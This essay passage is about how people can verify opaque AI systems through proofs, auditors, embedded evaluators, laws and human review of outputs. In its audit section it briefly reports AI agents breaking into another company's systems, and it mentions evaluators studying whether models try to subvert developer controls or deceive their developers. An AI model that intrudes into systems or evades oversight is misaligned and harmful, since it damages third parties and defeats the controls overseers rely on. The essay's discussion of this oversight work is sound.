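If there are 20 pairs of enemies and even one pair shares a table, each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the host. Her chance of avoiding exposure for 270 rounds is at most (19/20)²⁷⁰, or about one in a million. The sceptic learns nothing about the plan, because the two numbers he sees each time are a random pair of different numbers. On a computer, commitments replace the envelopes.

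Cryptographers can turn the claim that a computer carried out a calculation correctly into a puzzle like this one, though in practice they use faster methods. A vendor that runs the X-ray program on its own servers could therefore prove that the weights behind c gave a particular image a score of 0.92. These proofs are still slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could produce a proof for a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, whereas the run itself takes a fraction of a second on suitable hardware.

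In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that governments use such tools to show that they had applied the same announced procedure to everyone. The makers of COMPAS could have used them to prove to Loomis that his score came from the same formula as everyone else's, while keeping the weights secret. He would still not have known whether the formula was accurate or whether a judge should use it.

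A proof that a program was run does not show that the procedure is a good one, so someone has to judge that separately. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its annual visa lottery because its program had mistakenly drawn about 90 per cent of the winners from people who applied on the first two days. If the department had committed to the faulty program in advance and proved that it had run it, the proof would have been valid, but the lottery would still have been unfair. The X-ray program also needs the other controls, because every score can have a valid proof even if the network is responding to the portable machine.

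### Who checks the auditor

An audit firm can be a black box to a hospital, which sees only the program that goes in and the certificate that comes out. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. If a second auditor checks the first, somebody presumably has to check the second.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that since the eighteenth century, states have set up bureaucracies to deal with processes that no official could survey. These bureaucracies were also hard to survey, so states created further institutions to monitor and audit them. Schliesser expects language models to speed up this cycle as organisations build them into their procedures.

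In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident, spending six days in total at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers of the investigators' report were therefore relying indirectly on opaque systems, but they could take this into account because the investigators disclosed it.

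An auditor may also have a reason to be lenient, particularly if the developer chooses and pays her. Suppose half of all programs meet a standard. A strict auditor passes 95 per cent of the good programs and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so about 83 per cent of the programs she certifies are good. An auditor who is afraid of losing clients passes 99 per cent of the good programs and 80 per cent of the bad ones, so only about 55 per cent of the programs she certifies are good, slightly more than the 50 per cent among all programs.

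The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

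The repeated measurements also suggest how the regress can stop. Checking an auditor takes much less work than repeating her audit. If she has falsified a fifth of her readings, a technician who repeats 15 of them at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false reading. The technician could be dishonest too, but anyone with the right instrument can measure the same chimney again, so the regress ends, as Hardwig wanted, with a person who has the evidence.

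This works for the X-ray program, because a second auditor can rerun the test and compare the scores with the patients' final diagnoses. It is harder when an auditor reports that a model never tried to deceive its developer during months of internal use. Another auditor could check a sample of the records, but she would need access to them, and nobody can measure deception as reliably as technicians measure smoke.

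### Confidence at a distance

Auditors also have to decide whose confidence to take seriously. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems in American nuclear missiles. The people who built and tested the systems knew how much judgement had gone into the official accuracy figures. Opponents of the missiles, such as supporters of bombers, also had many doubts, including that test missiles flew west across the Pacific but would fly north over the Arctic in a war. The most confident people were those in between, who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty is lowest in the middle.

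A certificate could easily leave out doubts that the people who built a system have about it. Suppose a vendor's engineer knows that a program did much worse on portable images in its test, and that nobody understands why. The sales brochure gives only the overall accuracy of 97.4 per cent, and the certificate states that the program meets the standard. A hospital manager who reads these documents doesn't learn about the problem, and she may well be more confident in the program than the engineer is.

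MacKenzie sketched the pattern from interviews rather than measuring it, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In 2005, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers were so attached to their models that they underestimated the models' faults, while scientists who worked with observations could be more critical. An auditor should therefore talk to the engineers without simply adopting their opinions. Engineers are more likely to mention their doubts if their employer hasn't chosen which of them may speak to the auditor.

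### Trusting the institutions

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that people can't properly trust something that is not transparent, and that the available ways of explaining neural networks still leave them opaque to most observers. He proposes looking at the wider system of people, organisations and technology around an AI program, rather than only at the program. He thinks that if this system becomes more trustworthy, people will have better reason to trust the AI within it.

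This has practical advantages. A patient cannot examine the network's weights, but she may be able to find out whether the hospital records the program's mistakes, who can switch it off, and whether the vendor has to report faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many dangers depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. An organisation can also answer for what it does, which Koskinen thought nobody could fully do for an opaque program's results.

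But the vendor, the auditor and the hospital may all be honest and careful and still not suspect that the network responds to the portable machine. Their honesty gives the patient reason to believe that they have reported the evidence fairly, though it doesn't improve the evidence. Schliesser's point about bureaucracies also applies, since a large hospital or regulator can be as opaque to a patient as a neural network. Von Eschenbach's proposal works best alongside the controls on the program, because someone still has to test the program.

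### Laws and a voluntary accord

Governments have started to build such institutions for the most capable AI models. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and request access through an interface or to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission published an evaluation, a user could infer that the developer had not been free to choose the examiners. Without a published evaluation, the user can infer only that a developer takes a risk by hiding something.

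Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules for AI developers. These are compliance audits, so a clean report would indicate that a developer had met its legal duties. How much a user learned about the model would depend on how demanding those duties were. The British accounting scholar Michael Power warned in 1997 that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control, as TÜV Rheinland did with the implants. Bills in Congress would require independent audits nationally, but none had become law by late November 2026.

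California has chosen to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest likely to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would make later spot checks possible. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

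The laws do not require any developer to be audited. A user could look up a registration number to learn who the auditor was and which independence rules she had to follow, but not whether she was good at her job. The state will also give credentials to a smaller group, called Independent Verification Organizations, and the value of those credentials will depend on how strictly the state selects the organizations.

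The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work before there are any agreed minimum standards to audit against. For now, users can infer little more from a company's signature than that it has made a public promise and would be embarrassed to break it.

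### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone further and invited outside evaluators to work inside the company. Outsiders used to have much less access. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR later separated, tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the model's risks without testing the final version and doing its own retraining. In 2025, for a review of one of its risk reports, Anthropic showed METR internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees.

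In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. If METR reports as planned, readers could infer that skilled outsiders had looked widely and reached their own conclusions, but would still have to trust METR, which Anthropic chose. METR has disclosed some of its own weaknesses, including that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

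Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics thought these agreements fell short of his promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

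If MacKenzie was right about where doubts are found, the limits on conversations are a serious weakness. An engineer worried about a test may not want her employer to know she has contacted the evaluators.

The terms do let readers see some of the gaps. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo may explain publicly how its access limited the work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report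 the refusal.

Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to distinguish some gaps in the evidence from evidence that nothing was wrong. They could not conclude much about models that OpenAI trains after the four months or did not show to Apollo. They would learn even less from an evaluator that had to keep the restrictions on its work secret. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic said that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

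The four assessors also have different relationships with OpenAI. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's own tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but users have less reason to treat it as an independent assessment.

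Even a thorough, independent report may not lead to fixes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If evaluators find a serious fault in a model, a customer needs to know whether the developer fixed it before release and whether anyone outside the company tested the fixed version.

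## Human review at the point of use

Even a program that has passed a thorough audit will sometimes be wrong about a particular patient, and the last person who can notice is usually the one who reads its output. A radiologist who receives a score of 0.92 for pneumonia can do several things with it:

- look for a defeater, such as a sign that the patient is a child when the vendor tested the program only on adults
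- compare the score with what she already knows, such as the patient's temperature
- ask for a second opinion, from a colleague or from a blood test
- decline to act on the score, for example by waiting a day and taking another X-ray

She can decline without knowing that the score is wrong, as long as she thinks waiting would harm the patient less than a mistake would.

### The reviewer's dilemma

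The radiologist needs the program mainly when she can't reliably tell from the image whether the patient has pneumonia, and in those cases she has little basis for correcting its answer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer more to a program as its outputs become harder to check.

The dilemma is most serious when the reviewer and the program do the same job with the same evidence. Review can add information when the radiologist has evidence the program lacks, such as the blood test. It can also help when a result is easier to check than to find, as when the program outlines a faint patch she had overlooked. Even a radiologist who makes more mistakes than the program may catch some of its errors if she makes hers on different images.

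Even then, she has to avoid spoiling correct results. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Then

accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e × c

Without review, the accuracy is 1 − e, so review helps only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the program errs on 5 per cent of images and she corrects half of those errors, she makes things worse overall by changing more than 2.6 per cent of the correct results. With a program that errs on 30 per cent, she could change up to 21 per cent of them. Reviewers therefore have to become more careful as programs improve. (The formula counts all errors equally. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy from a reviewer who catches the most dangerous ones.)

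### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

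If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and did not measure how the doctors would have done with none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied naturally occurring errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

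The physicians' behaviour varied greatly with whether the citations seemed to support the answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Looking at the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where a source supported its answer and 65.8 per cent of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, most physicians who had been right deferred to it. There were only 23 such cases, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better.

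The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians would have done about five points better by accepting everything. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (c in the formula, about 34 per cent), but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right (f, about 10 per cent). That value of f is too high for a program this accurate. The physicians had no patient to examine, so they were close to the worst case of the dilemma.

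In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. More recent trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to a language model raised trained doctors' scores by 27.5 points, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors did with its help.

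Harm from wrong advice can look rare simply because the advice is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong output in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2 per cent. The program was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so this happened with one in ten of its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assisted estimates, they changed their answer to match the program's 67 times, and 38 of those changes were wrong, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good.

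Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

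### Helping reviewers do better

One obvious remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the program's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research showing that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But in a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, showing the AI's answer first did not lower scores overall. The 70 clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave its opinion second and 85 per cent when it gave it first, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so deferring to it was usually a good policy. The results might be quite different with a worse program.

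The trial also showed how a second opinion can lose its independence. When the AI answered second, it could see the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the two sets of diagnoses overlapped completely in 48 per cent of cases where the clinician answered first, but in only 3 per cent of cases where the AI answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the clinician's diagnoses from the AI until it has given its own.

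Another remedy is to warn people about doubtful outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the light could well be green for an error that ChatGPT made by itself.

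Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### When there is too much to review

Reviewers also run out of time. This is easiest to see in software companies, which record every step. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI may not account for all of the increase.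 The study's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, and the company turned to automated review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
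| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures suggest that people commented on about 65 changes for every 39 they commented on before. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

He and colleagues call the share of pull requests that developers merged "essentially flat", although it drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Neither figure shows that thinner review did no harm. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, since a reviewer who approves everything lets bad changes through along with good ones. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they miss faults that were fixed in other ways or that nobody noticed, such as a security hole.

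He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say that they can't rule out hidden costs. The flat rates don't show that human review was useless, because the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch.

Other studies suggest that people are reading less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for code written both with and without AI. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged open-source changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments than changes from people. He and colleagues also found slightly more comments on changes labelled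 as AI-written, after allowing for author, month and size. The main problem is probably the amount of code rather than any particular trust in AI.

### What scientists still control

People also exercise judgement long before an output appears. Humphreys later extended his worry about people losing their central place in science to machine learning, because they may be unable to translate a network's representations into familiar terms. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, thinks this is too pessimistic. He borrows from a debate about autonomous weapons, in which philosophers pointed out that somebody can be "in the loop" without understanding or influencing anything. He proposes two conditions for control over a scientific method:

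- *Tracking*: the method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
- *Tracing*: at least one scientist can follow how the method works, in terms that the field accepts.

Both conditions can be met to different degrees. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction meet both well, since they can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how they got the result. A network that diagnoses cancer from a stray mark on the image fails the tracking condition, because nobody can establish that it responds to the disease.

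Part of Ratti's reply to Humphreys is that the loss of control depends on the goal. Biologists can't turn a large network into an explanation of how a cancer develops, because they can't match its parts to genes and processes. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and tracking is possible again.

He also points out that people define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance. One common measure combines precision, the share of a program's alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

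F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one X-ray program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and a second has the reverse, so it finds more pneumonias. Both score 0.72 when β is 1. When β is 2, the second scores 0.82 and the first 0.64, and when β is one half, these scores are swapped. As with Rudner's thresholds, the choice of β depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Developers make similar choices about data, since including records from a poor district might make a collection more representative but leave more gaps in it.

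Ratti accepts that this control is partial, and that the networks also influence biologists. Networks are better at prediction than explanation, so biologists who adopt them may start to favour questions that call for predictions.

He argues convincingly that people haven't left science. But the people who build a system make most of the choices he describes. They have picked the data and the value of β before a score reaches the radiologist. She may be able to choose which patients she uses the program for. Even if the developers chose very well, she could not tell from that whether this particular score of 0.92 was based on the lung or on a label.

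### Believing a result and acting on it

A doctor who has good reason to believe an algorithm's result still has to decide what to do about it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine and argue that a doctor needs a justified belief before acting, but that the belief alone does not justify the action.

One example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the algorithm's result and say they put safety first.

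A simple rule shows how they can disagree. If p is the probability of infection, a doctor should treat when

p × harm of waiting if the baby is infected > (1 − p) × harm of needless antibiotics

A doctor who considers the first harm nine times as bad as the second should treat whenever the risk is above 10 per cent. One who considers it only twice as bad should wait until the risk is above 33 per cent. If the algorithm correctly puts the risk at 20 per cent, the first doctor will treat and the second will wait, though neither has misread the result.

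Patients' values matter as well. A program might rank treatments by how long they extend life, even if a particular patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma therefore want systems to offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects from the system or the doctor. They think the doctor must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but does not need to explain how the algorithm works. Like Peters, they deny that responsibility requires full understanding, since doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners.

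So a doctor who can't improve on a program's diagnosis can still use it to choose a treatment, but a hospital should not count that choice as a check on the diagnosis. Similarly, the judge who sentenced Loomis could decide how much a high risk of reoffending should count against probation, but he could not tell from the score whether the risk was actually high.
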